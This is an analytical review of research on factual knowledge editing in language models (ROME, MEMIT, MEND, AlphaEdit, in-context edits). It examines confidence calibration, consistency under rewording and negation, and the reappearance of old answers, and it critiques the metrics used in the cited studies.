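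On paraphrases, by contrast, mean confidence is low, at 36% to 56% across all ten models. Underconfidence there is therefore a substantial finding, even though confidence is only about 10 to 16 points below accuracy in most of the base models. In Llama 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, ECE equals the absolute value of MCS. That can happen only if no bin is overconfident, so the average doesn't combine underconfident groups of edits with overconfident ones.

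Mean confidence is higher on zsRE paraphrases, at 72% to 80% outside Mistral and 51% to 63% in the two Mistral models. The edit-prompt figures for zsRE contain two apparent errors. For Qwen2.5, ROME has an accuracy of 0.983 and an MCS of +0.055, which would mean a confidence above 100%. A missing minus sign would explain this. For the instruction-trained Llama 3, the MCS of −0.074 is larger in magnitude than the ECE of 0.038, which is impossible under their formulas. The other edit-prompt entries for Llama and Qwen give a mean confidence of 90% to 93%.

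### Did editing cause the underconfidence?

Hasegawa and colleagues describe an "underconfidence shift", a fall in MCS after a successful edit. After ROME, MCS fell in all ten models on the Wikidata paraphrases, but on the edit prompt it fell in six and rose in four.

Some of the accuracy figures from before editing are doubtful. The unedited Qwen2.5 models had an accuracy of exactly zero on both datasets. Models of that size know many of these facts, so the scoring probably failed to recognise their answers. A model with zero accuracy can only look overconfident, so any successful edit will appear to shift it towards underconfidence.

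Hasegawa and colleagues suggest that editing produces the shift because it only needs to make the new token more probable than the others. That doesn't describe ROME very well, since its stopping rule normally requires a probability of about 95% per token. The rule doesn't apply to paraphrases, but it offers a simpler explanation of the edit-prompt results. Mean confidence ends up in the low nineties, so a model that gives the right answer 98% of the time is underconfident by about 5 points.

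The paper also reports that instruction training, which tends to make models overconfident, partly cancels the effect of editing. On Wikidata paraphrases, the instruction-trained model had an MCS closer to zero in all five pairs. But in four of them, mean confidence differed by less than 2 points, while accuracy was 2 to 13 points lower in the instruction-trained model. The scores were closer to zero mostly because the edits worked less often, which is not how a developer would want to improve calibration.

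The main result would reverse if "correct" meant true instead of matching the edit target. In the base Llama 3, 98.6% of answers on the Wikidata edit prompts matched the false target, so at most 1.4% could have been true. The model's mean confidence was 94.1%, which made it overconfident by about 93 points. On paraphrases, at most 31% of its answers could have been true, and it was overconfident by at least 23 points. These are the relevant figures for someone who asks the model a question without knowing about the edit.

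Hasegawa and colleagues give the example of a company's question-answering system that sends out an answer automatically if its probability is above a threshold and otherwise passes the question to a person. They worry that underconfidence would send correct answers to staff unnecessarily. If an edit is false, the system might send out the wrong answer or pass the question to a person, depending on how the question is worded. Llama 3's average probability, for example, is above a 90% threshold for the edit prompt but below it for paraphrases.

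### Comparison with MEND and in-context edits

MEND did much worse than ROME in Hasegawa and colleagues' experiments. Its accuracy on the Wikidata edit prompts ranged from 7% to 73%, and its mean confidence from 12% to 70%. In *Has this Fact been Edited?*, MEND was among the methods that raised probabilities most, but that analysis kept only successful edits and used different models. MEND could make an answer very probable when it works and still have a low average confidence because it often fails.

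IKE produced the highest confidence. On the Wikidata edits, its mean confidence ranged from 93% to nearly 100% for the edit prompt and from 54% to 85% for paraphrases. Stating a fact in the prompt raised the fact's probability more than rewriting the weights did, at least for direct questions about that fact.

An in-context edit can raise the new answer's score but still leave the old answer more probable, which helps in understanding weight edits. *Decoding by Contrasting Knowledge* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the scores that Llama 2 (7B, chat version) gives to the first token of each answer. In one case, the prompt stated that the official language of France is English and asked for the official language of the country of Marcellin Champagnat, who was French. The statement raised the score of "English" from 12.2 to 17.1, but "French" still had 17.6. The difference of about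 0.5 makes "French" 1.7 times as probable as "English" (e^0.516 ≈ 1.7).

Bi and colleagues call facts like this "stubborn knowledge" and think the model became too confident in them during pre-training. A statement in the prompt favors the new answer in the same way for every fact, which may not be enough to overtake a strong old answer. By contrast, ROME's search takes more steps or makes a larger change when the old answer is strong, up to its limits, so the final probability on the edit prompt should depend less on how confident the model was before.

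### What probability should an edit produce?

A probability of 95% may be too high or too low, depending on the evidence for the new fact. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) treats editing as a case of *belief revision*, the philosophical problem of how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new. The paper takes Bayesian reasoning as the standard, so how much the agent's degree of belief should change depends on the strength of the new evidence and on what the agent believed before.

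Nobody can compute the right Bayesian answer for a model trained on the internet, so Hase and colleagues built a small artificial dataset for which they could. They took 100,000 facts from Wikidata and wrote ten sentences for each, containing only a subject, relation and object, such as "Arthur Green occupation architect". At least six of the ten gave the true object, and the others could be wrong. Some relations depended on others. For example, where a person studied affected their likely occupation. They trained a model with 83 million parameters on this text, and it memorised more than 90% of the facts.

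They then fitted a Bayesian model to the same text. For a simple fact, it works by counting:

P(o) = (1 + n_o) / Σ (1 + n)

where n_o is the number of sentences that give the object o, and the sum runs over all possible objects. An edit counts as a number of extra sentences in favour of the new object.

An invented example shows how much evidence near-certainty requires. Suppose that a person studied at either Yale or Harvard, and that seven sentences say Yale and three say Harvard. Adding one to each count gives Harvard a probability of 4/12, or 33%. One more sentence for Harvard raises it to 5/13, or 38%. To reach 95%, the agent would need 148 more sentences instead of one, since (4 + 148) / (12 + 148) = 0.95. An edit that raises Harvard to 95% after one statement therefore has the same effect as 148 sentences would have on the agent.

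Hase and colleagues gave each edit the smallest weight that would bring the Bayesian probability to at least 95%. They edited the language model by fine-tuning a rank-one change to its feed-forward layers for 40 steps, a method they describe as extremely similar to ROME in their setting. Half of the edits confirmed the training text and half contradicted it.

Editing brought the model's probabilities on the edit prompt closer to the Bayesian agent's, reducing the average difference from 23 percentage points to 5. A 5-point difference would result if the edited model gave the new answer a probability of nearly 100% when the Bayesian agent gave it 95%. This is a guess, since the paper doesn't report the average probability, but it is likely because the model was trained towards a single answer for 40 steps.

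The good result is partly due to the experiment's design. Every edit called for near-certainty, which this kind of training produces. A harder test would use edits that justify only 40% or 70% confidence in the new answer and check whether the model's probability stopped there. With the usual one-hot target and nothing to stop training early, the probability would presumably keep rising.

The edited model rarely made the correct changes to facts that should have changed as a consequence of the edit. For example, one edit changed Grace Stone Coates's education to San Salvador University, which in this artificial world makes her most likely a politician instead of a Hollywood producer. The model learned the new university but did not change her occupation. When an edit should have changed a downstream answer like this, the model gave the right answer only 1% of the time. In these cases, its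 probabilities were off by 59 points on average, up from 34 before the edit.

The higher probability of the new answer also did not carry over to the model's probability that a statement of the same fact was true. The model had learned sentences that end in "is true" or "is false". Ideally, its probability for an object should equal its probability that the full sentence is true. The average gap between the two rose from 40 points before editing to 52 afterwards. The model was very small and never learned logic well, and Hase and colleagues expect that larger ones might do better.

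Larger models can also express doubt in words. Hase and colleagues point out that a model could show 80% confidence in an album's name by giving the name a probability of 80%, or by giving a probability of 100% to a sentence that names the album and states 80% confidence. ROME and MEMIT act on the probability of the name, not on what the model writes next about its certainty, so a target probability of 99% does not imply that the model would express certainty in words.

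There is still a case for near-certainty. Hase and colleagues argue that if everyone trusted a new belief, developers would want the model to accept it however strongly it conflicted with what the model had learned. A developer who has checked an election result doesn't want the model to weigh it against thousands of older web pages. On this view, the developer's checking is the evidence, and a probability of 95% might even be too low. However, the same editing procedure would make a rumour just as probable.

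In their later work on calibrated edits, Qiu and colleagues instead estimate the target from human feedback, so that the model should give each answer as often as people do. This standard is less suitable for plain facts, because the share of people who give an answer can differ greatly from the strength of the evidence for it.

### Where near-certainty holds

After a single ROME edit, the new answer is nearly certain on the edit prompt, though the exact probability depends on how it is measured. The 99% figures come from probability gaps on CounterFact or from the first token alone. When Hasegawa and colleagues multiplied token probabilities across whole answers in newer models, the average was 90% to 94%. Mistral is an exception because ROME failed on about four in ten of its edit prompts, so its average reflects failed edits more than uncertain ones. For MEMIT, the evidence of near-certainty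 covers only single facts written to one layer, not the large batches it was designed for.

No method's average confidence on paraphrases was close to 100%. Failed edits explain only part of this. In the base Llama 3, mean confidence on Wikidata paraphrases was 54.7%, and the edit worked on 69.0% of them. Even if confidence had been zero on every paraphrase where the edit failed, it could have averaged no more than 54.7 / 69.0, or 79%, where the edit worked. The same calculation gives limits of 77% to 80% for Llama 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5.

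Even when the edit carried over to a new wording, these models gave other continuations at least a fifth of the probability on average. Some of those continuations would be the old answer, and some would be the new answer in different words, such as "the Syrian Arab Republic" for "Syria". Telling the two apart requires sampling text from the models.

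## Does the new answer survive repeated sampling, rewording and related questions?

Average probabilities put only loose limits on how often an edited model repeats its new answer. If the model gives the edit target a probability of p at temperature 1, the chance that ten samples for the same question all match it is p¹⁰. Hasegawa and colleagues found a mean confidence of 94.1% on the Wikidata edit prompts for ROME edits in the base Llama 3. The chance of ten matching samples, averaged over the edits, is therefore between 54% and 94%. It is 54% if every edit target has a probability of 94.1%, and 94% if most targets have a probability of 100% and the rest have a probability of zero. On paraphrases, where mean confidence was 54.7%, the limits are 0.2% and 55%.

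Narrowing that range requires samples, and Gu and colleagues have come closest to collecting the right ones. They found that a model's responses vary more after a single edit, but this doesn't quite show that the edited answer itself varies more.

### Six rewordings, five samples each

Gu and colleagues used SPUQ (Sampling with Perturbation for Uncertainty Quantification), which rewords a question and measures how much the answers change. For each fact, a language model writes six rewordings of the question. The model under test answers each one five times with random sampling, giving 30 responses before the edit and 30 after it. Another model turns every response into an *embedding*, a vector that lies close to the vectors of texts with similar meanings.

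One half of the score measures how much the answers to a single rewording differ from each other:

U_within = (1/6) Σⱼ (1/5) Σᵢ ‖hᵢⱼ − h̄ⱼ‖

Here hᵢⱼ is the embedding of the i-th response to rewording j, and h̄ⱼ is the average of that rewording's five embeddings. The other half measures how far apart these averages are, over all 15 pairs of rewordings:

U_between = (1/15) Σ ‖h̄ⱼ − h̄ₗ‖

Gu and colleagues call the two halves aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. U_within is low when sample agreement is high, and U_between is low when the model answers in the same way however the question is worded. The final score is the relative change in their average:

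U = (U_within + U_between) / 2

ΔU = (U_after − U_before) / U_before

They tested zsRE, a set of facts recently added to Wikidata, and a set of counterfactual edits based on Wikidata:

| Method | Model | zsRE | Recent facts | Counterfactual edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Llama 2 (7B) | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| ROME | Llama 3 (8B) | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 (7B) | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.49 |
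| MEMIT | Llama 2 (7B) | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| MEMIT | Llama 3 (8B) | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 (7B) | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 (8B) | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| AlphaEdit | Qwen2.5 (7B) | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.53 |

Variation rose in every case. On zsRE in Llama 2, for example, it rose by 57% after a ROME edit and by 44% after a MEMIT edit.

Gu and colleagues attribute the increased variation to interference inside the model. A closed-form update can't change the output for one key without slightly changing it for others, and they think these small changes make the model's knowledge less coherent. Their own results give reason to doubt that this is the whole explanation. IKE changes only the prompt, so it can't damage the weights, yet variation still rose by 40% on zsRE and 79% on recent facts when they tested it on Llama 3.

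### Why the rise is hard to interpret

The score can rise even when an edited model answers each rewording more consistently than before. Suppose that U_within and U_between are both 0.4 before an edit, and that afterwards U_within falls to 0.2 while U_between rises to 1.0. Their average rises by 50%, from 0.4 to 0.6. An edit could easily do this by making the new answer nearly certain on some rewordings and leaving the old answer in place on others. Gu and colleagues don't report U_within and U_between separately, even in their appendices, so readers can't tell from the table whether this happened or whether repeated samples disagree more.

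Separate figures would also need some care, because U_between includes sampling noise that belongs in U_within. Five samples give only a rough average. The difference between two such averages has two-fifths of the variance of a single response, and the distances in U_within reflect four-fifths of it. The ratio of U_between to U_within would therefore be about √(2/4), or 0.7, even if rewording the question made no difference.

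The embeddings cover the whole response, not just the answer. In one published example, a ROME-edited model is asked who built most of the Great Wall, answers "Ming Dynasty" and then lists unrelated quiz questions. If five samples all began with "Ming Dynasty" but continued with different quizzes, their embeddings would be far apart even though the answers agreed.

ΔU is a relative change, so it also doesn't show how much the responses varied to begin with. A 57% rise could take the score from 0.10 to 0.16, in which case the model would still be very consistent, or from 0.70 to 1.10.

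Some of the questions are also oddly worded. The six rewordings range from a change of one or two words to what Gu and colleagues call abstract or metaphorical language. One of the latter turns a plain question about which artist created the album *Call the Doctor* into one about a "sonic architect" whose genius "birthed this auditory masterpiece". A model might answer that version differently for reasons unrelated to editing. The comparison with the unedited model controls for this only if the strange wording affects both models equally.

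For Llama 2 on the two Wikidata sets, the rewordings may not ask about the edited fact, because the procedure first has a model write a claim about the subject and then builds the questions from that claim. In the sample record, the edit concerns the siblings of Basil Hamilton, but all six rewordings ask which actor plays Basil Hamilton in the television series *The Americans*. The largest figure in the table, 0.86 for MEMIT, comes from one of these sets, so it probably measures how much the edit disturbs other facts about the subject.

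In the Llama 3 tests, Gu and colleagues added an instruction to reply "I don't know" when unsure. A model that always gives this reply has almost no variation in its answers, so nearly any edit that gets it to answer will raise the score. This may be why the score for recent facts, which an unedited model is less likely to know, rose by 49% to 58% in Llama 3 but only 12% to 22% in the other two models.

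The zsRE figures are probably the cleanest, because the reworded questions there are actually about the edited fact. They support the claim that responses vary more after an edit, by about a third to a half in most cases. They don't show whether the short answer varies more when someone repeats a single question.

### When the first token is right and the rest is wrong

An edited model can begin its response with the edit target and then contradict it. Gu and colleagues edited a model to answer "Yes" when asked whether the basketball player Klay Thompson had ever changed teams. Its response began with "Yes" but then said he had spent his entire career with the Golden State Warriors. In another example, a model edited with MEMIT to place the Leaning Tower of Pisa in France listed five countries, starting with France, before saying the tower was in France.

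Gu and colleagues note that standard scores typically compare only the first generated token with the edit target, so an edit like Thompson's counts as a success. A first-token probability of 99% has the same weakness because it describes only how the response starts. The model computes every later token from a prompt that now includes "Yes".

To see how common the problem is, they wrote 20 edit questions, along with related questions that the edit should leave alone, and had two annotators rate the full responses from 0 to 5. A response gets 5 if it is essentially correct, 4 if it has a factual error after the beginning, and 3 if the error comes at the beginning. Lower scores are for inconsistent, irrelevant or garbled text.

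| Method | Edit question, before → after | Related questions, before → after | ΔU |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 3.90 → 3.50 | 3.68 → 3.23 | 0.35 |
| MEMIT | 3.75 → 3.15 | 3.78 → 3.05 | 0.43 |
| ROME | 3.05 → 2.40 | 2.65 → 2.08 | 0.54 |

The annotators rated responses lower after editing in every case. Gu and colleagues also take the table as evidence that ΔU tracks quality, since the method with the biggest rise in variation has the worst ratings, but differences in the starting scores weaken this evidence. The "before" scores come from unedited models, so they should be about the same in all three rows if the questions and the model are the same. They differ by 0.85 on the edit question, which is more than any method lost on it after editing. Averaged over all the questions, MEMIT lost more points than ROME (0.68 against 0.60), although ROME lost a larger share of its lower starting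 score. With three methods and 20 edit questions, the ratings can support the general point about bad continuations but not much more.

The comparison of teacher forcing with free generation by Yang and colleagues is a much larger test of the same problem. Besides QAEdit, they ran it on 10,000 records each from CounterFact and zsRE, with one edit at a time and the version of ROME that uses consistent keys. The teacher-forced test also cuts the output to the length of the correct answer and gives credit for each matching token. If a four-token answer goes wrong only at the first token, it still scores 75%. In free generation, the model writes until it reaches a natural stopping point, such as a full stop or a new line, before the judge scores the answer. These are the results for Llama 3 (8B):

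| Prompts | ROME, teacher forcing | ROME, free generation | MEMIT, teacher forcing | MEMIT, free generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, edit prompt | 99.9% | 87.7% | 99.8% | 88.2% |
| CounterFact, paraphrase | 42.2% | 49.1% | 51.6% | 55.7% |
| zsRE, edit prompt | 99.6% | 82.0% | 98.2% | 80.3% |
| zsRE, paraphrase | 97.1% | 78.9% | 96.1% | 78.1% |

On edit prompts, between one in eight and one in five edits fail when the model has to write the answer itself. Text after the answer can affect the result because the judge is given everything up to the stopping point. Yang and colleagues found that two other methods, GRACE and WISE, mostly failed by giving the right answer and then adding wrong information. ROME and MEMIT lost much less.

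On CounterFact paraphrases, by contrast, scores are slightly higher in free generation than under teacher forcing. The same difference appears with Mistral but not with Llama 2. I think it arises because teacher forcing gives credit only when the edit target comes immediately after the prompt, so a model that writes "the city of Glasgow" instead of "Glasgow" loses credit, whereas a judge would accept it. If so, some of the low confidence on paraphrases comes from the model wording the new answer differently, and sample agreement there would be higher than target probability suggests. About half of the CounterFact paraphrases still fail under either test.

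### The new answer in other questions about the subject

An edit can also make a model give the new answer too consistently, even to questions where it doesn't belong. *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) introduced the EVOKE benchmark to measure this. It has 1,489 false edits, and most of its questions mention the edited subject or relation but have a different correct answer.

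One of their examples is an edit which makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft. A *multi-hop* question, which requires combining the new fact with another one, asks which college the founder of Microsoft attended. "Steve Jobs" is not a possible answer to that. Other questions keep the subject and change the relation (when was Microsoft founded?) or keep the relation and change the subject (who founded Amazon?). A last group states the new fact first and then asks about a different subject. Zhang and colleagues measured the average probability of the edit target in GPT-J on all of these:

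| Question | Unedited | After ROME | After MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop | 0.27% | 41.03% | 25.80% |
| Same subject, different relation | 0.63% | 54.15% | 33.45% |
| Same relation, different subject | 0.31% | 2.51% | 0.95% |
| New fact stated first, different subject | 4.60% | 26.13% | 18.30% |

After a ROME edit, the model assigns the edit target more than half the probability on questions about other properties of the subject. The correct answer was more probable than the edit target on 80% of these questions before editing and on 7% afterwards. At temperature 1, about half the edited model's responses to such questions would start with the wrong answer.

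ROME's formula makes this unsurprising. The key depends only on the text up to the end of the subject's name, so "Microsoft was founded by" and "Microsoft was founded in" produce the same key and retrieve the same new value. The search chose that value to make "Steve Jobs" nearly certain after one continuation. Later layers must use the remaining words to determine whether the new value is relevant, and they often fail. A question about Amazon produces a different key, so the third row of the table hardly changes.

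Editing also raised the average probability of the correct answer to multi-hop questions, from 5.2% to 18.0% with ROME and 18.5% with MEMIT, so the edited model does sometimes reason from the new fact, although the probability of the edit target rose more.

MEMIT looks better than ROME in GPT-J. Zhang and colleagues suggest that spreading the change over several layers helps, and they found some support for this when they varied the number of layers. But the number of layers can't be all that matters, because the order reverses in Llama 2 (7B). There, on questions about the same subject, the edit target's average probability rose from 0.7% before editing to 21.8% after ROME and 39.1% after MEMIT.

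When Zhang and colleagues added paraphrases to MEMIT's search, the edit carried over better to new paraphrases, but the edited model did worse on every other task, probably because it learned to give the new answer regardless of phrasing. Adding statements of other facts about the subject worked better.

Their remedy, Learn the Inference, changes the search objective to pull the edited model towards the predictions that the unedited model makes after reading "Imagine that Microsoft is founded by Steve Jobs". With this change, the edit target's average probability in ROME-edited GPT-J fell from 54% to 10% on questions about the same subject, and from 41% to 11% on multi-hop questions. Paraphrase success fell only from 99.3% to 96.3%. As in the early-stopping experiment by Gupta and colleagues, much of the extra probability seems to have been unnecessary for the edit.

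### Negation and true-or-false questions

If the model has learned a fact, adding "not" to the prompt should change its answer. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested this with nine editing methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit but not ROME. In one example, they edited the model to give English as the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, then asked it to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not".

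They also made edits from negated sentences, to teach the model that her mother language is *not* English, and tested these edits with both versions of the prompt. The table gives the share of MEMIT edits in Llama 3 (8B, instruction-trained) after which the model produced the edit target, "English" in this example. The model should not produce the target in the cases shown in the two middle columns.

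| Dataset | Edit "is", test "is" | Edit "is", test "is not" | Edit "is not", test "is" | Edit "is not", test "is not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 81.5% | 97.8% |
| zsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 83.5% | 94.8% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 79.0% | 95.6% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 43.6% | 73.7% |

For most of the datasets, negation makes surprisingly little difference. The position of the key also explains much of this, because "not" comes after the subject's name and so can't affect which value the model retrieves. An edit made from the negated sentence still searches for a value that makes "English" probable and stores it under "Danielle Darrieux".

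Liu and colleagues' conclusion that all nine methods "collapse entirely" on all four datasets is too strong for Wiki-Counterfact, where MEMIT produced the edit target on only 6% of negated prompts. Their tables also have no row for the unedited models, so some of the 69% may be completions that the model would have written anyway. Darrieux's real mother tongue was French, so "English" is a reasonable way to complete the negated sentence even before editing.

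Each model had also received 2,000 edits in batches of 100, and damage from so many changes could account for some of the errors. The experiment shows that MEMIT-edited models often ignore a negation under these conditions, but the rate could differ for a model with only one edit.

In the second test, the model labels a statement of the new fact as true or false. In Llama 3, MEMIT had 98.2% edit success on CounterFact, but the model labeled only 64.6% of the edited statements as true. In Qwen2.5 (7B), the figures were 93.4% and 37.3%. A user could therefore get "English" almost every time they ask for Darrieux's mother tongue, and "False" when they ask the same model whether her mother tongue is English.

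These percentages probably make the gap look somewhat larger than it is, because Liu and colleagues dropped every statement that the model called true both before and after the edit, but kept those that went from true to false. AlphaEdit also showed almost no gap on Wiki-Counterfact in Llama 3, scoring about 65% on both tests. Still, the result agrees with what Hase and colleagues found in their much smaller model, where raising the probability of an object did not carry over to judgements about the full sentence. The search for a new value measures only the probability of the edit target, so it doesn't train the model to write "True".

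### When the old answer comes back

An edit can look perfect and still give way when the prompt mentions the old answer. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call this "superficial editing". They put one of three kinds of text in front of the edit prompt:

- A short Wikipedia summary of the old answer. After an edit that moves the headquarters of the CTV Television Network from Toronto to London, the prompt opens with a description of Toronto.
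- The old answer repeated several times, such as "Apple" ten times before a sentence about who employs Tim Cook.
- A question that contains the old fact, such as whether Microsoft created Internet Explorer 10.

None of these contradicts the edit. The table gives the share of prompts on which the edited model returned to the old answer, for facts from CounterFact and instruction-trained models:

| Text in front of the prompt | ROME, Llama 3 (8B) | MEMIT, Llama 3 (8B) | ROME, Qwen2.5 (14B) | MEMIT, Qwen2.5 (14B) |
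|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia summary | 55% | 53% | 60% | 74% |
| Old answer repeated | 62% | 40% | 49% | 79% |
| Question with the old fact | 38% | 37% | 68% | 66% |

Without the added text, edit success on the same facts was at least 98.5%. The models generated the most probable token at each step, so the failures with the added text occurred because the old answer had become more probable than the new one, not because of unlucky sampling.

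These rates apply only to prompts on which editing had already failed. Xie and colleagues limited the test set to prompts on which the old answer had returned after an edit with at least one of ROME, MEMIT and MEND, so a figure of 55% means 55% of those prompts. The paper reports how many prompts met this condition (1,011 for CounterFact) but not a rate for all edits, which must be lower.

To find the cause, Xie and colleagues ran the edited model with and without the added text and copied internal states from one run into the other. The added text suppressed the new answer in the earlier layers, at the end of the subject's name. In later layers, at the end of the prompt, certain attention heads (components of an attention block) brought in the old answer. They interpret this as original knowledge that the edit left behind. The heads may also, or instead, be copying the old answer from the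 prompt, since all three kinds of added text name it and attention heads can pick up earlier words.

### Before and after the subject's name

The position of the changed words relative to the subject's name explains most of these results. Changing the name or the words before it alters the key and can weaken the edit, while changing the words after it does not alter the key.

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Keys to Robust Edits*, measured this weakening in Llama 2 (7B), with 400 facts from CounterFact and one edit at a time. An edit succeeds if the edit target is the model's top answer:

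| Prompt | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Edit prompt | 100% | 99.3% |
| 512 tokens of unrelated text added | 89.8% | 92.3% |
| Paraphrase | 63.8% | 71.9% |
| Subject rephrased | 61.0% | 73.3% |
| Subject's tokens in random order | 13.0% | 30.0% |

Renaming the subject made edits fail about as much as rewording the whole prompt did. For example, an edit that puts Slovenia in Antarctica may fail for "the Republic of Slovenia". The last row is less worrying than it looks, because a scrambled name no longer clearly refers to the subject, so an ideal edit might well not apply to it.

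Yan and colleagues also compared the keys directly using kᵀC⁻¹kₑ, the product that determines how strongly a ROME edit affects a prompt (α). On a scale where the original key scores 1, rephrased and scrambled names generally scored below 0.4, and some scored no higher than random keys. With unrelated text in front of the prompt, scores ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. At a score of 0.4, the edit would add only 40% of the intended change to the old value. Yan and colleagues say that editing adds to the stored knowledge rather than replacing it, so the model can still give the old answer when the match is weak.

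Added text can weaken an edit slightly even when it doesn't mention the old answer. Yang and colleagues found that putting ordinary task instructions before a question lowered ROME's teacher-forced success in Llama 3 from 98.5% to 93.0%, and MEMIT's from 96.5% to 90.7%. These losses are small, as is the loss from 512 tokens of random text. The new answer is fairly stable as long as the subject keeps its name and the prompt doesn't mention the old answer.

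The new answer appears where it doesn't belong when the question changes but the name stays the same, as in EVOKE and the negation tests. It fails when the name changes or the old answer appears in the prompt, and it often doesn't carry over to true-or-false judgements. Repeating one question doesn't test for these problems, because every sample starts with the same prompt and the same key. A user who repeats the edit prompt is therefore testing the new answer where it is strongest.

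## What happens to confidence after many edits?

A developer can make many edits in a batch or in a sequence. In a *batch*, the method solves for all the new facts together and changes the weights once. In a *sequence*, each edit starts from the model produced by the earlier edits. ROME writes one fact at a time, so it can only make many edits in sequence. MEMIT can write a single batch or a sequence of batches, as it would if someone updated a model every week.

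MEMIT fits all the new facts in a batch together, using a least-squares compromise among them. When edits are made in sequence, the standard formulas protect only the keys that come from ordinary text and have no term for the facts that earlier edits wrote. A later edit can therefore weaken an earlier one, and small errors can build up.

### One large batch

In the MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues wrote up to 10,000 CounterFact facts into GPT-J. These are the scores at 10,000:

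| Method | Edit success | Paraphrase success | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% |
| MEMIT, one batch | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |
| ROME, in sequence | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4% | 77.0% | 46.9% |

Fine-tuning had the highest edit success, but it made the model's text so repetitive that generation entropy fell from 622 to 294. With MEMIT, entropy was 620.

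ROME did well up to 10 edits and was degrading by 32. Each of its three scores compares the probabilities of two answers, so a model that ranks the two at random gets about 50% on all three. ROME's scores of about 50% after 10,000 edits therefore don't mean that half the edits survived. On zsRE, where the edit target has to be the top answer, edit success after 10,000 edits was 21.0% for ROME and 96.7% for MEMIT.

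MEMIT's edits clearly survive a large batch in GPT-J, but results from GPT-J may overstate how well MEMIT works in other models. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* found that MEMIT could handle batches of up to 4,096 facts in GPT-J, 1,024 in GPT-2 XL and 256 in Llama 2 (7B) when it changed only one layer. Spreading larger batches over several layers helped in the two GPT models but not in Llama 2.

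Yoon, Gupta and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?*, divided 4,096 edits to Llama 3 (8B) into batches of different sizes. A single batch of 4,096 had the worst edit success but did the least harm to neighbouring facts, and batches of 1,024 gave the best overall result. This may be partly because they had tuned λ, MEMIT's weight on old knowledge, at a batch size of 1,024.

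### Long sequences

Long sequences of edits do more damage. In the early-stopping paper, Gupta and colleagues wrote 10,000 CounterFact facts in successive batches of 100. After the last batch, MEMIT's edit success was 81.0% in Llama 2 (7B) and 49.7% in Llama 3 (8B). Paraphrase success in Llama 3 was 49.3% and locality was 51.3%, so all three scores were close to the 50% expected by chance, as ROME's were in GPT-J.

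The collapse in Llama 3 probably came long before the ten-thousandth edit. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, tested the same model after every batch of 100 MEMIT edits. Edit success and general ability were stable at first, fell rapidly after about 1,000 edits, and were almost gone by 2,000. Yang and colleagues, using the stricter free-generation test, found that current methods averaged only about 10% success after 1,000 sequential edits.

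Gupta and colleagues think growth in the edited weights causes part of the harm from many edits. After 10,000 MEMIT edits, the edited matrices in Llama 3 had more than ten times their original norm (overall size). The edited layers then supplied about 85% of the total size of the vectors the model adds up to produce its output, so the other layers contributed little. Penalizing this growth raised MEMIT's final edit success in Llama 3 from 49.7% to 85.7%, which is good evidence that the growth causes much of the harm.

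Other methods and models degrade at different rates. In *UniEdit* (2025), which benchmarks several editing methods, ROME declined most steeply over a sequence of edits and AlphaEdit declined much less. ROME did well in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which edits models that generate text by refining it over several passes instead of strictly left to right. About 99% of edits still worked after 100 in a row, although locality fell from 100% to about 73%.

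These studies report success rates, not the probability of the edit target after thousands of edits. Gupta and colleagues give a 77% average for MEMIT in Llama 3, but it comes from a separate test on 1,000 facts with a batch size of one, not from the 10,000-edit run, so it is closer to a single-edit figure than to a measure of confidence after many edits.

### Confidence in an edited fact as others accumulate

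*CaseEdit* (Reddy and Kuo, 2025) tracked probabilities over a sequence of edits. Its dataset has 900 edits that give household objects an unusual use, property or place, such as changing the use of a butter knife from spreading to tightening screws. The test is a multiple-choice question with the old answer, the new answer and three distractors. Confidence is the model's probability for each option, rescaled so that the five add up to one. Pure guessing would give the new answer 0.20.

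These are the probabilities of the new answer, for edits made one after another to Llama 3.2 (3B):

| Method | Unedited | 1 edit | 10 edits | 100 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| MEMIT | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| ROME | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| MEND | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Confidence falls with every method. After 100 edits, AlphaEdit keeps about half of its lead over guessing, and MEMIT keeps a tenth.

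Even after one edit, confidence is only 0.40, far below the 0.90 or more that ROME usually produces on the edit prompt. The question format probably explains much of this gap, because the test measures the probability of a letter from A to E, which was not part of the objective when ROME searched for a new value.

Edits still counted as successes despite the model's low confidence. Reddy and Kuo report that, in a separate test with 50 objects edited in sequence, the model chose the new answer 93% of the time with AlphaEdit and 90% with MEMIT. These rates are compatible with an average probability near 0.3 for the new answer if the other four options share the rest fairly evenly.

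Reddy and Kuo don't state how many questions they averaged the probabilities over, so some of the smaller differences could be noise. The unedited model also scores exactly zero on questions about objects that nobody edited, though it should get most of them right, so something may be wrong with the scoring of the 50-object test. The direction of the change is still believable, because it agrees with the falling success rates in longer sequences.

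### Confidence in facts nobody edited

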